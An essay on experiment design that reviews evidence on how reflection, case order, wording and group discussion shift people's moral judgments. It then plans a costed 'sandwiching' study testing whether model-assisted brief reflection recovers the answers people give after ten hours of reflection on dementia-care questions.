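People's moral judgments change even when they don't set out to reflect. In an online experiment, 288 people, nearly all of them British, rated six sacrificial dilemmas on a seven-point scale and rated them again about a week later. On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a dilemma, and those who did moved by nearly two points. In 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint of the scale, for example from thinking that someone should sacrifice one person to save five to thinking that he shouldn't.

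Participants might have thought about the dilemmas in the meantime, so the researchers brought 241 of them back for a third round. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again, whereas most of the changes should have lasted if people had made them for good reasons. Nearly half of the participants had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, but only 16% said this had changed their minds, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changes.

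The experiment tested only brief judgments, so it shows that the brief tier is unsteady but not whether the top tier is. It also shows how much to expect people's answers to change when they have no particular reason to change them. A person's two ratings differed by about 0.95 points on average, equivalent to 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A gap between tiers would have to be large to stand out from this variation in individual answers, although group averages are much steadier. People who have spent a weekend on a question are probably steadier than people who have spent a minute on it, but researchers can only find out by asking them again.

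### Trained philosophers and the order of the cases

If long reflection steadied people's moral judgments, philosophers' judgments about trolley problems should be very steady, because their field has discussed these problems since the 1960s. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which cases were presented influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced other people. Three years later, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they reported that the effect persisted in a larger experiment designed to help philosophers avoid it.

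The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They judged two cases in random order, the Switch case and either the Footbridge case or a version of it in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Half of the participants received no special instructions. The others had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case, and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to different versions of the case. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for those without special instructions.

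People who judge Footbridge first usually condemn pushing the man, and then judge Switch more harshly to be consistent. Switch's average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). So the order also affected how many people gave both cases the same rating.

| Participants and cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
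|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Switch and Footbridge | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Switch and trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The order effect was no smaller among philosophers than among other academics. The enforced reflection did not reduce it, and neither did familiarity with the cases, claimed expertise, or having had a stable opinion beforehand. The ethics specialists seemed especially susceptible, but there were only 99 of them, so the difference may be due to chance.

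Wording influenced the philosophers too. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants could either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% when they were described in terms of people dying.

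The failure of the reflection instructions is weak evidence about what a weekend of reflection would do, because a minute and a half is so short. The failure of expertise is more worrying, because many of these philosophers had thought about the cases for years. But the design forced people to commit to a judgment on one case before seeing the other. People in a top tier could read all the cases before judging any, which would remove that pressure.

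Seeing every case may not be enough, however. After seeing them all, participants in the 2012 experiment said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers accepted it if they had seen Switch first, compared with 46% if they had seen Footbridge first. When two pairs of cases were ordered to push people in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among those with a philosophy PhD and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. The order made no difference to whether non-philosophers accepted the doctrine, perhaps because they did not connect it with the cases.

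Schwitzgebel concludes that skill in philosophy partly consists in finding principles to justify judgments that have other causes. That would be worse for a top tier than wavering, because its members could turn an accident on Friday evening, such as which example came up first, into a well-argued principle by Sunday, with no trace of where it came from.

The larger experiment did not reproduce this result. In it, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, though only 66 philosophers were in the condition most like the original, too few for a proper comparison. There is much stronger evidence that order influences the judgments themselves. In *A Response to Critiques*, Schwitzgebel (2015) grants that two critiques of the research make valuable points but still argues that such judgments may be too unstable to support philosophical theories.

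Training may help with some biases. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five of them. The philosophers were clearly influenced by only one, whether outcomes were described as people saved or people dying. Laypeople were also influenced in a case where a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. They were more willing to approve if the question mentioned the swimmers who would be saved than if it mentioned the fisherman who would be killed. That difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing five biases, and neither was the philosophers' advantage across all five scenarios. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can tell without experiments which biases training removes. A top tier therefore has to be tested on the kinds of question it will answer.

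### Choices that analysis makes worse

The philosophers were no better than other people on most of these tests, but they were not clearly worse. Some psychologists have found that analysis can make judgments worse. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated with those of trained tasters at .55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was .11. Wilson and Schooler attributed the difference to people giving too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words.

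The trained tasters are a questionable standard, since a student may reasonably like a jam that experts don't. A later experiment by Wilson's group avoided this problem by using people's own satisfaction as the standard. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their choice a few weeks later.

These were small experiments on matters of taste, where a person may know what she likes without being able to say why. Whether to legalise assisted dying depends much more on reasons that people can state and compare. Even so, the experiments suggest that the top tier's members should not have to justify every answer in writing. If they had to, someone might drop an objection to a policy just because she found it hard to explain.

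### The people one reflects with

Long reflection usually includes discussion, which can also distort people's views. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) reports that research on small groups typically finds that they become more extreme. If ten people mildly favour cutting public spending, most of the arguments they hear from each other will be for cutting it, and they may leave strongly in favour.

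Esterling and colleagues looked for this effect in a one-day meeting about the American budget deficit. The organisation AmericaSpeaks held it in 19 cities at once in June 2010, with nearly 3,000 participants. It randomly assigned them to tables of about ten, each with a trained moderator, and gave them balanced reading material. Before and after the discussion, participants rated six proposals, including tax rises and cuts to defence and social security. By chance, some tables were mostly liberal and others mostly conservative. If groups polarise, conservatives surrounded by other conservatives should have moved especially far to the right.

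Participants moved towards the politics of the others at their table, but liberals, moderates and conservatives did so to about the same extent. The researchers found the same pattern in data from a 2007 meeting on health care in California. Participants who found the discussion informative also tended to become more open to policies from the other side. For example, liberals became more open to spending cuts, and conservatives to taxes on the rich.

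This is reassuring about polarisation but less so about the top tier, because the table had a large influence on people's views. A moderate seated with conservatives ended the day with more conservative views than she would have had among liberals. People at the same table also moved together on particular proposals in ways that their ideology did not explain. They gave their final ratings in private, which makes simple conformity less likely, but the views they reached after reflection still depended partly on random table assignment.

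Researchers who estimate the noise ceiling from a second top-tier group should hold separate discussions for that group. If members of both groups sit at the same tables, they will be influenced by the same people, and their answers will look more reproducible than they are. Moving each participant between several tables would also help, because no single set of companions would have much influence.

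Long discussion can also leave people almost as divided as before. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) spent months discussing threats to humanity. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute later organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics exchanged arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

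When two groups remain far apart on a factual question after careful thought, at least one of them must be far off. On questions of value, lasting disagreement may only mean that people want different things. The top tier then has a range of answers, and an average of the two groups would describe hardly anyone's considered view. Help for brief reflectors should therefore bring them to a similar range.

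### People who stay for twenty hours

People who complete twenty hours of reflection differ from those who drop out. They may have more free time, care more about the issue or enjoy arguing. Suppose 100 volunteers start with an average support of 50 out of 100 for a policy, and 60 of them finish. If those 60 averaged 58 both before and after, reflection did not change their average. Yet comparing them with a brief tier drawn from all the volunteers would show a gap of 8 points. A model could close this gap by making people answer like those who tend to finish.

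Even short studies lose many participants. In the experiment with three rounds of dilemmas, 461 people began and 241 remained in the final analysis; the others dropped out or failed attention checks. At the AmericaSpeaks meeting, 22% of those who answered the first questionnaire did not answer the last. If 60% of those who answered both supported a proposal, support in the full group could be anywhere from 47% to 69%, depending on the views of those who did not answer the last one. AmericaSpeaks had also recruited through local groups and could not compel anyone to come, so Esterling and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kind of person who attends such events.

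Researchers can reduce the problem by recruiting everyone for the full twenty hours and only then randomly assigning some of them to answer briefly. Both tiers will then consist of people willing to commit the time. Researchers should also pay those who leave early to answer the final questionnaire, and compare the finishers' last answers with their own first ones. They still would not know what people who would never sign up for such a study would think after twenty hours.

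### Different routes to different answers

Even if the top tier avoided all these problems, and its members were well informed, unbiased and representative, it might be only one of several equally good top tiers with different answers. Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after ideal reflection. On this view, the result of the reflection makes something valuable for her, rather than revealing a truth that was already there. Nothing outside the process can then show that it went well, and a different process with a different result would have an equal claim to be right.

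Requiring a process to give the person all the relevant information may not be enough to make it the right one, because facts alone don't determine how someone should weigh her mother's wish to die against her own wish to keep her mother alive. The order in which she learns the facts may also matter. One sister might read nurses' accounts of painful deaths and then disabled people's accounts of feeling pressure to die, while another reads them in the reverse order. If each interprets the second set in light of the first, they may reach opposite conclusions from the same information.

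A person could instead choose the process she trusts now. However, people are often unsure which process to trust, and this approach would make it impossible for her to be wrong about it. She might reasonably lose faith in a method of reflection when she saw that it would lead her to give up something she cherishes. Asking which process she would choose after ideal reflection doesn't help either, because that assumes we already know what ideal reflection is. Many bad processes would also pass this test, since a successfully brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing. And a longer process could always check the result of a shorter one, so a week is no more the right length than a year.

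Different processes of reflection may still lead to many of the same conclusions, though. Hardly any sensible form of reflection would lead someone to conclude that a patient's pain doesn't matter. Where the conclusions differ, a person can treat them as advice and decide how much weight to give them. Someone with no settled view has little to lose by following that advice, but someone with firm convictions may give up something she cares about for the sake of a fairly arbitrary procedure.

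The top tier in a sandwiching experiment can therefore give good advice, but its answers can't be assumed to be correct. Experimenters can vary the route of reflection at random and measure how often the answers differ, at least over a few days. When they do differ, no further measurement will show which answer is correct.

### Whether people are the source by definition

One might reply that people's own judgments have to be the standard, because human values are whatever humans value. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues about using AI to help people oversee AI, similarly claims that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI systems on questions of human values. A reader named Charlie objected, and Sophie Bridgers answered for the team.

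She accepted that the word "accurate" was misleading. People can misjudge their own values, for instance under time pressure. But if no human would endorse an AI system's action even in the best conditions, that action is not in line with human values. She therefore preferred to say that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to obtain. Charlie agreed.

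They still disagreed about what to do when people are inconsistent. Bridgers wanted to improve the conditions in which people judge, through deliberation, incentives for careful thought and AI assistance. For example, a group could discuss a series of questions, and an AI system would use the discussion to draft principles for its own behaviour. The group would criticise the draft, and the system could point out where the criticisms contradicted what the group had said before.

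Charlie doubted that this would work, because people are not very consistent even in neutral settings and their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read. Some people may also think that snap judgments are an important part of being human. Charlie would rather have AI systems learn a notion of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. A committee is also a physical system, so it would not need to meet if an AI system could predict it accurately. Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate, and argued that people would have to check them.

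That is the purpose of the prediction version of sandwiching, in which researchers compare forecasts of what people will say after reflection with what they actually say. Charlie's approach would need the same kind of experiment, because a model needs evidence from people who read different things to learn which of a person's values stay the same when the reading list changes.

But the definition does not specify which human answers to use. A person is as much the source of information about her values when she answers in ten seconds as after a week. Bridgers relies on people's judgments in "best case" conditions, which someone has to define.

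### What a top tier would have to show

The best reply to all these objections is that the top tier only needs to be better than the brief tier. The experts in the exam experiment got one question in ten wrong and were still a useful standard. Most of the evidence against long reflection is compatible with this claim. The philosophers were about as biased as other people, and the answers that changed from week to week were brief ones. The studies of jam and posters do suggest that thinking can make answers worse, as does the South African sanitation survey, in which people's stated prices were further from what they actually accepted after a night's thought. But a top tier that is merely no worse than the brief tier would be useless as a standard, so experimenters need positive evidence that it is better. They can look for it in four places.

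**Agreement from different starting points.** Researchers could randomly give half of the top tier the case for a policy first and the other half the case against, with briefings that different teams have written. They would then measure how far apart the two halves are after the first briefing (D₀) and at the end (D₁). The share of the initial difference that has disappeared is

C = 1 − D₁/D₀

In the trolley experiment, the order of the cases moved ratings of Switch by 1 point. If a weekend of reflection reduced that to 0.2 points, C would be 80%. Researchers would also need to measure the final distance between two groups with the same starting point, as a noise ceiling. The halves should hear different speakers, since one persuasive speaker could bring them together without giving good reasons.

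A reader of Schwitzgebel's 2012 summary suggested that warning people about the effect of order might help. Schwitzgebel replied that a warning could weaken the effect, or strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that people's answers could become stable but wrong.

To test whether changes of mind last, the researchers would ask the same questions again a month later. If someone moved from 60 to 40 during the weekend and now says 45, she has kept 15 of the 20 points. They would need a control group that did not reflect, because people who give unusually high or low answers tend to give more ordinary ones the next time. The changes of mind about sacrificial dilemmas would probably fail this test. Some effects of the deliberative poll in Dallas were still visible after a year. Passing is only moderately strong evidence, since people can remember their answers or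 hold on to a mistake.

**Better factual knowledge.** The top tier should do better than the brief tier on a quiz about relevant facts, and the people who learned most should account for much of the change in opinion. This check is the closest thing to an answer key. Yudkowsky's Fred, who wants the box with the diamond in it, can choose better once he knows which box that is, whatever else we think about ideal reflection. However, a one-sided selection of true facts can raise people's scores while misleading them, so advocates on both sides should approve the questions. The check also helps little with trolley problems, because there are no further facts to learn.

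**Endorsement by the person who changed.** Researchers could show each participant her first and last answers and ask which one she now stands by and why. She should see the actual answers because some people in the three-round experiment said they had changed their minds when their ratings had not. Her approval afterwards is weak evidence on its own, for the same reason that the brainwashed person's approval is. It would be stronger evidence if she had said beforehand which influences she would trust, such as new facts and unfamiliar arguments, and which she would not, such as tiredness or a charming speaker. The researchers could then compare her explanation with that list.

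The brief tier could also judge the reasons people gave for changing their minds, without knowing which answer those people ended with. If brief reflectors accept the reasons, that is a good sign, because they haven't gone through the process that might have distorted the top tier's judgment. A rejection is harder to interpret, because brief reflectors, like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, may not have reflected enough.

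Without agreement and persistence, there is no definite answer for the assisted tier to match. The other two checks, knowledge and endorsement, give evidence that the answer is an improvement and not just a change. A top tier may pass on one question and fail on another, so researchers should run the checks on each question separately. If people with different briefings end up far apart on assisted dying, the researchers could leave that question out or accept any assisted answer between the two results. They should choose before they see the assisted answers, or they could make almost any method look successful.

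## A feasible experiment, worked through with numbers

A study of attitudes to dementia care illustrates the whole design. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are planning assumptions except those with a named source.

### The questions

Suppose researchers want to know what people would think, after much more reflection, about care-home residents whose present wishes conflict with those they had before dementia. Participants rate four proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support):

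- A care home should serve meat to a resident who asks for it, even if she was a strict vegetarian before her illness.
- It should let a married resident who no longer recognises her husband start a relationship with another resident.
- Doctors should withhold antibiotics from a resident who seems content if she asked in writing, before her illness, to go untreated at this stage.
- When a resident keeps asking for her dead husband, staff should tell her that he is out.

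Most people react quickly to such cases, but few have thought them through. There is also a lot to learn, such as how much people with advanced dementia remember and what makes them distressed. The researchers ask participants at the start whether they have cared for someone with dementia, and spread those who have evenly across the groups.

Before choosing questions, they check whether deliberations on them have been published, because a model might know the results. This rules out the 65 proposals in DeliberationBench. Questions about AI are also a poor choice, because talking to a model about any topic may change what people think of chatbots.

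Each scale needs a "no opinion" option. Without one, someone who has never considered the question will probably choose 50, and her first real opinion will look like a change of mind. In the three deliberations analysed in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), participants had this option and took the first survey before seeing any briefing. In the dementia study, people who choose it also say which way they lean, so that the researchers can calculate the results with and without them.

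### Tiers and arms

The brief tier has one minute for all four questions. A middle tier has 20 minutes and a balanced briefing. The top tier spends about ten hours over two weeks: three hours reading, four in moderated discussions in groups of ten, and three thinking alone and writing down reasons.

A second top-tier group does the same with its own moderators and a briefing written by different people, who haven't seen the first briefing. The noise ceiling therefore includes the influence of whoever chose the facts and arguments.

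| Group | Before the final answers | People who finish | Paid time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief alone | One minute to answer | 1,000 | 6 minutes |
| Equal time without a model | 20 minutes with a briefing | 1,600 | 24 minutes |
| Brief with model help | 20 minutes with a briefing and a model | 1,600 | 24 minutes |
| Unrelated conversation | 20 minutes talking to a model about travel | 400 | 24 minutes |
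| Top tier, first briefing | Ten hours | 245 | 10 hours |
| Top tier, second briefing | Ten hours | 245 | 10 hours |

Paid time in the short groups includes a few minutes for consent and background questions. The middle tier also serves as the equal-time group, so any difference between it and the group with model help shows what the model added to the briefing. If the travel group's answers differ from the brief group's, then chatting to a model, or just spending 20 minutes in a study, changes people's answers.

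The model is instructed to present the best case for each side, ask what the participant thinks of it, and recommend nothing. Li and colleagues limited their model to two or three sentences at a time, which would be sensible here too. In each of the two briefing groups, half the people get the first briefing and half get the second.

The last arm needs no extra participants. A random half of each top-tier group also gives one-minute answers at the start, and the model uses these to predict the same people's final answers.

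To keep the groups comparable, all participants agree beforehand to take a ten-hour place if they win one by lottery, as about one in eight will.

### How many people

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. To detect a difference of Δ points between two separate groups, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers, 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. If σ is 25 points, a 5-point difference requires 392 people per group, or 784 altogether.

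If the same people answer before and after reflecting, the formula loses the factor of 2, and σ becomes the standard deviation of individual changes. If that is 20 points, 126 people are enough. Twenty points is a reasonable assumption, since the standard deviation was about 22 in the conversations that Shen and colleagues studied. It is compatible with the earlier value of σ if people's first and final answers correlate at .68.

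The comparison is a little unfair, because a study in which all 126 people reflect cannot measure how much their answers would have changed without reflection. Adding a control group that answers twice without reflecting raises the requirement to 251 people per group, or 502 in total, which is still well below 784.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) encourages researchers to ask the same people twice whenever possible. It estimates that detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be 5 points here, takes about 1,000 people in total with separate groups, but only 200 to 600 with repeated questions. Asking twice did not noticeably change the effects in the paper's six experiments. However, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler,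 2025) tested 13,163 Americans and found that asking twice made effects slightly but consistently smaller. It still recommends asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision outweighs the small bias.

Those experiments tested the effect of a short piece of information or a change of wording within a single survey. Someone who has spent two weeks defending her first answer in a discussion group has more reason to stick to it. In Douala, people seemed to stick to their first answers even after a single interview. The dementia study therefore uses separate groups for its main comparisons.

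Recruiting many more brief participants than long reflectors saves money, because a brief participant spends six minutes and a long reflector spends ten hours. With 1,000 people in the brief group, 245 long reflectors are enough to detect a 5-point gap, instead of the 392 needed with equal groups. At $20 an hour, the 608 extra brief participants cost about $1,200, and using 147 fewer long reflectors saves $29,400.

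These 245 are the top-tier members, from both briefing groups, who gave no first answers. The other 245 are left out even if a test finds no sign that their first answers influenced their final ones. With 245 people on each side, the test would reliably detect only a difference of 6.3 points or more, so it could easily miss a smaller influence.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, examine a closely related mistake. They consider experiments in which each person goes through two conditions, and the first may affect responses to the second. Researchers often test for this carryover and combine the data from both rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less power than the test for the main effect, and that using it to decide whether to combine the data typically produces confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. In one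 demonstration, they used real data from 453 people on a three-point scale and subtracted 0.2 points from the second answers of everyone who had gone through the conditions in one of the two orders, but the test still didn't detect carryover. They advise researchers to justify combining the rounds on substantive grounds and to report how much carryover would overturn the result.

Carryover would be a problem if, to save money, each participant answered two questions alone and two with the model. Suppose the model's help moves answers 5 points towards the top tier. People who have the model first may keep looking for the other side's arguments afterwards, which moves their unaided answers by 3 points. The second round then shows a difference of only 2 points, and the average of both rounds is 3.5 instead of 5. Separate groups avoid this because each participant answers either alone or with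 the model, never both.

The comparison between 20 minutes with the model's help and 20 minutes with the briefing alone needs the most people. Suppose the gap is 10 points, the model's help recovers half of it, and the briefing alone recovers a quarter. The two groups then differ by 2.5 points, and detecting that difference takes about 1,570 people per group.

These formulas also assume that participants' answers are independent, but Esterling and colleagues found that the opinions of people at the same table shift together. If 5% of the variation in final answers is between discussion groups of ten, 245 long reflectors provide only as much information as 169 independent people. The smallest gap the study can reliably detect then rises from 5 to 5.8 points.

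### Hours and cost

Li and colleagues paid $20 an hour and lost a fifth of their 1,465 recruits during a half-hour study, partly because participants had to finish in groups of three. More people will probably leave during a two-week study. If 30% do, 700 people have to start in the top tier for 490 to finish.

| Participants | People | Hours | Pay at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier, finished | 490 | 4,900 | $98,000 |
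| Top tier, left after three hours on average | 210 | 630 | $12,600 |
| Model help | 1,600 | 640 | $12,800 |
| Equal time without a model | 1,600 | 640 | $12,800 |
| Unrelated conversation | 400 | 160 | $3,200 |
| Brief alone | 1,000 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Total | 5,300 | 7,070 | $141,400 |

Moderators and briefing writers might add $30,000 and a pilot another $25,000, for a total of about $200,000 before staff salaries and recruitment fees. The top tier accounts for 78% of participants' pay. A study that only compared people with their earlier selves could use 126 people in each top-tier group, which would reduce the total pay for those who finish from $98,000 to $50,400.

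Pay should not depend on how much people say. Li and colleagues gave a $2 bonus to participants in the groups that wrote the most messages, which suits a study of discussion but would reward the wrong thing in a study of reflection.

### When to stop

Since most of the money goes to the top tier, the researchers need to learn early whether there is a gap. In the pilot, 126 people answer the questions, reflect for ten hours and answer again. The average change on each question has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the average change on a question is below 6.5 points, a true gap of 10 points is unlikely, and the researchers drop that question. If fewer than three of the four questions remain, they stop the study.

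The minimum gap is 10 points because the number of participants needed quickly becomes too large for smaller gaps. With a gap of 5 points, the comparison between model help and equal time would need about 6,300 people in each group. Many questions will fall short of the minimum, as the one on capital gains would have in Dallas.

The pilot will sometimes reject a good question because people stuck to their first answers. That mistake costs less than paying for a top tier that turns out to agree with the brief tier. The pilot will also reject questions on which many people change their minds in opposite directions, although these may still suit the prediction version. The questions that pass will probably show somewhat smaller gaps in the main study than in the pilot, because some of them passed by luck.

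Under a second rule, applied at the end, the researchers report R, the share of the gap recovered, only if the gap exceeds the noise ceiling by at least 8 points. The estimated effect of the model's help on a single question has a margin of error of about 2 points. This translates to 25 percentage points of R when there are 8 points to recover, which is imprecise but still informative, and to 66 when there are only 3. Two groups of 245 would differ by nearly 2 points by chance, so a question with a gap of exactly 10 only just qualifies. For this calculation, the researchers repeatedly draw 245 people at random from each of the larger groups, so that all the samples are the same size.

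They publish these rules before collecting any data, as Hewitt and colleagues did with their conditions and main research questions. The plan should include the wording of the four proposals, how they will treat "no opinion" answers, and the main comparison, which is model help against equal time. They also fix the version of the model and deposit its forecasts before the top tier finishes. Otherwise they could try twenty prompts and report only the one that happened to work.

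### What the forecasts have to beat

In the prediction version, the model sees the first answers of 245 long reflectors and forecasts their final ones. The simplest baseline is that nobody changes. A better one is that everyone moves towards the average, as people with extreme answers tend to do even without reflecting. With a correlation of .68 between first and final answers, the best guess for someone who said 90 when the average was 50 is 77. A model could produce the same forecast by making every answer more moderate, without modelling what people learn from reflection.

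The assumptions used for the sample sizes also imply how large each baseline's typical (root-mean-square) error would be.

| Forecast | Error if the group's average stays the same | Error if it moves 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 22 |
| Movement towards the average | 18 | 21 |
| Movement towards the average, plus the correct group shift | 18 | 18 |

So a model that predicted the group shift exactly, but had no information about individuals, would reduce the error from 21 points to 18. To do better, it would have to predict which people will change their minds. The researchers can get the correlation and a rough estimate of the group shift from the pilot, so they can include the last row as a baseline too.

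Another baseline is the model's unaided answer. The researchers ask the model for its own rating of each proposal, without giving it any information about the participants, and use that rating as the forecast for everyone. If the forecasts based on people's first answers are no more accurate, the model has made no use of those answers.

The researchers need to word the prompt carefully, because a model may treat a person's first answer as a position to keep. In one experiment by Jang and colleagues, about half of the simulated debaters changed sides when the prompt did not repeat their starting position, but far fewer did when one line restated it. Just asking their main model the survey questions again changed 16% of its answers. The researchers should therefore ask for each forecast several times, average the results, and compare them with forecasts for the same people after two weeks without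 reflection.

### The model against other people

Ten hours is about as much as someone could reflect in a day, so the top tier can also test an informal conjecture about language models. The conjecture is that if everyone reflected for a day, a given person's moral judgments would be closer to the model's than to most other people's. A more tentative addition is that after much longer reflection, most people would end up closer to each other than to the model.

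To test the first part, the researchers measure how far each long reflector's final answers are from the model's answers and from every other long reflector's final answers. If the conjecture is right, the model's answers will be closer to each long reflector's than those of more than half of the other long reflectors are.

On a single question, this is too easy. Suppose the top tier's median answer is 50 and the model also says 50. A woman who says 70 is 20 points from the model and further from everyone who says less than 50. The same is true for anyone on either side of the median, so a model that gives the median answer is at least as close to each person as about half of the others are.

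The brief tier's median answer is a fairer comparison, because anyone can obtain it without long reflection. If the model's answers are closer than that median to the long reflectors' answers, the model has anticipated some of the effect of reflection. If they aren't, the conjecture may still be true as stated, but only because the model gives answers near the middle of the range.

For the second part, the researchers compare how far apart two randomly chosen people's answers are after one minute, 20 minutes and ten hours. They choose pairs from different discussion groups, since people who have talked to each other may agree for that reason alone. If people's answers get closer to each other with time but no closer to the model's, the model's advantage should shrink and might eventually disappear. The original conjecture was about judging possible futures for the whole world, so four questions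 about care homes can test it only on a small scale.

### Whether anyone reflected

Time spent is a poor measure of reflection, because someone can leave a briefing open without reading it. The usual alternative is a set of trick puzzles, but many people know the answers. Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, found that between 40% and 74% of their 473 participants had seen each of four standard puzzles before, compared with 5% to 32% for four new ones.

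Their own test asks people to write what they would do in two awkward situations. In one, a doctor has prescribed a drug and a popular health influencer warns against it. A language model then records which sources people relied on and what reasons they gave. The test takes about 12 minutes. People who did better on the new puzzles tended to plan better research and pay more attention to fairness. But the test measures a general tendency to reflect, so it would not show whether anyone had thought about dementia care. The dementia study could use it at the start to check that the groups are alike, and later to see whether the less reflective people dropped out.

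A more direct method is to have people list, before and after the two weeks, every reason they can think of for and against each proposal. Someone who begins with one reason for her own view and ends with three on each side has evidently considered something new. The top tier must also pass the checks described earlier, including a quiz on the facts in both briefings.

The quality of the discussions is less informative, because people can argue well without listening to each other. Li and colleagues scored their discussions on seven criteria, including how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that had prepared with the model scored above the median group that had watched a video. But in the simulated debates by Jang and colleagues, discussions in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as the others on all but one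 measure.

People's ratings of their own understanding can be misleading too. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who wrote down their thoughts alone afterwards rated their understanding of the policy lower than the video group rated theirs. The researchers think writing had shown these participants the gaps in their knowledge. A fall in self-rated understanding may therefore mean that reflection has begun.

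Writing down reasons could distort the answers, as it did in the jam experiment. To check this, the researchers ask each top-tier member for written reasons on only two of the four proposals, chosen at random. They also let her say that a reason is hard to put into words. If writing pushes opinions in a particular direction, final answers on the proposals with written reasons will differ from those on the proposals without them.

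Some members of the top tier will hardly reflect at all. The main analysis should still include them, because leaving them out would mean comparing the most diligent long reflectors with everyone in the brief tier. A second analysis can leave them out to see whether the gap between the tiers widens.

### Undisclosed AI use

People who spend ten hours on a question at home may ask a chatbot about it, which would make their agreement with the assisted tier less meaningful.

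*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) looked for signs of this in online surveys, such as a participant copying the question and pasting in text from elsewhere, or pasting something into every open-ended answer. It found such signs in 8% of participants in an ordinary five-minute survey on the recruitment platform Prolific. This method can wrongly flag people who paste their own notes, and it can miss people who use a browser extension that writes the answer without any pasting.

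Researchers have no dependable alternative. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 of them had noticed AI-written answers. Only five had used automated detectors, none of which is reliable in all cases. The survey found that the clearest basis for action was participants' disclosure, or rules that openly allowed AI use.

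A little undisclosed use of a model would shift the results only slightly. If 8% of the top tier adopted a model's answers, and those answers differed by 20 points from their own, the average would move by 1.6 points. If 40% did so, it would move by 8 points, nearly as much as the smallest gap the study accepts. The researchers therefore need to estimate how common undisclosed use is more than they need to identify each person who does it.

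The researchers could ask participants not to discuss the four proposals with a chatbot, log copying and pasting, and hold the discussions by live video. At the end, they would ask all participants about their AI use, promising that the answer won't affect their pay, and repeat the analysis without those who say they used it.

The researchers could also randomly choose a fifth of the discussion groups to do their reading and writing on supervised video calls. With 98 supervised people and 392 unsupervised ones, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 8 points or more, so the comparison would reveal widespread chatbot use but not occasional use. Supervision may also make people work harder, so if the answers differ, the researchers should check whether the unsupervised groups' answers are closer to those of popular chatbots.

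## What a successful result would and would not show

Suppose the dementia-care study succeeds, and on all four proposals 20 minutes with the model's help closes about 70% of the gap between one-minute and ten-hour answers, while 20 minutes with the briefing alone closes 25%. The safest conclusion is that the method works on these four questions. That alone is of little use, because the researchers already have the ten-hour answers. The method is worth having only if it also works on questions that nobody has spent ten hours on. Extrapolating values much further would also require it to work across wider gaps in reflection, and eventually to track views that nobody has had time to reach.

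### Questions outside the study

To test whether the method works on new questions, researchers must withhold some questions from its developers. One team uses half of the questions to adjust the model's instructions. Once the instructions are final, another team scores the method on the other half.

This test's precision depends mostly on the number of questions, however many people answer them. Suppose R, the share of the gap recovered, averages 50% on new questions, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between questions. With four held-back questions, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 2% to 98%. With twenty, it runs from 36% to 64%. If each long reflector can consider only four questions in ten hours, twenty questions require five times as many long reflectors, and the total pay for those who finish rises from $98,000 to $490,000.

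The held-back questions also have to differ in subject from the others. If they are all about care homes, success supports using the method only for care homes. Questions about prison sentences or farm animals would be a harder test, and researchers should report R for them separately.

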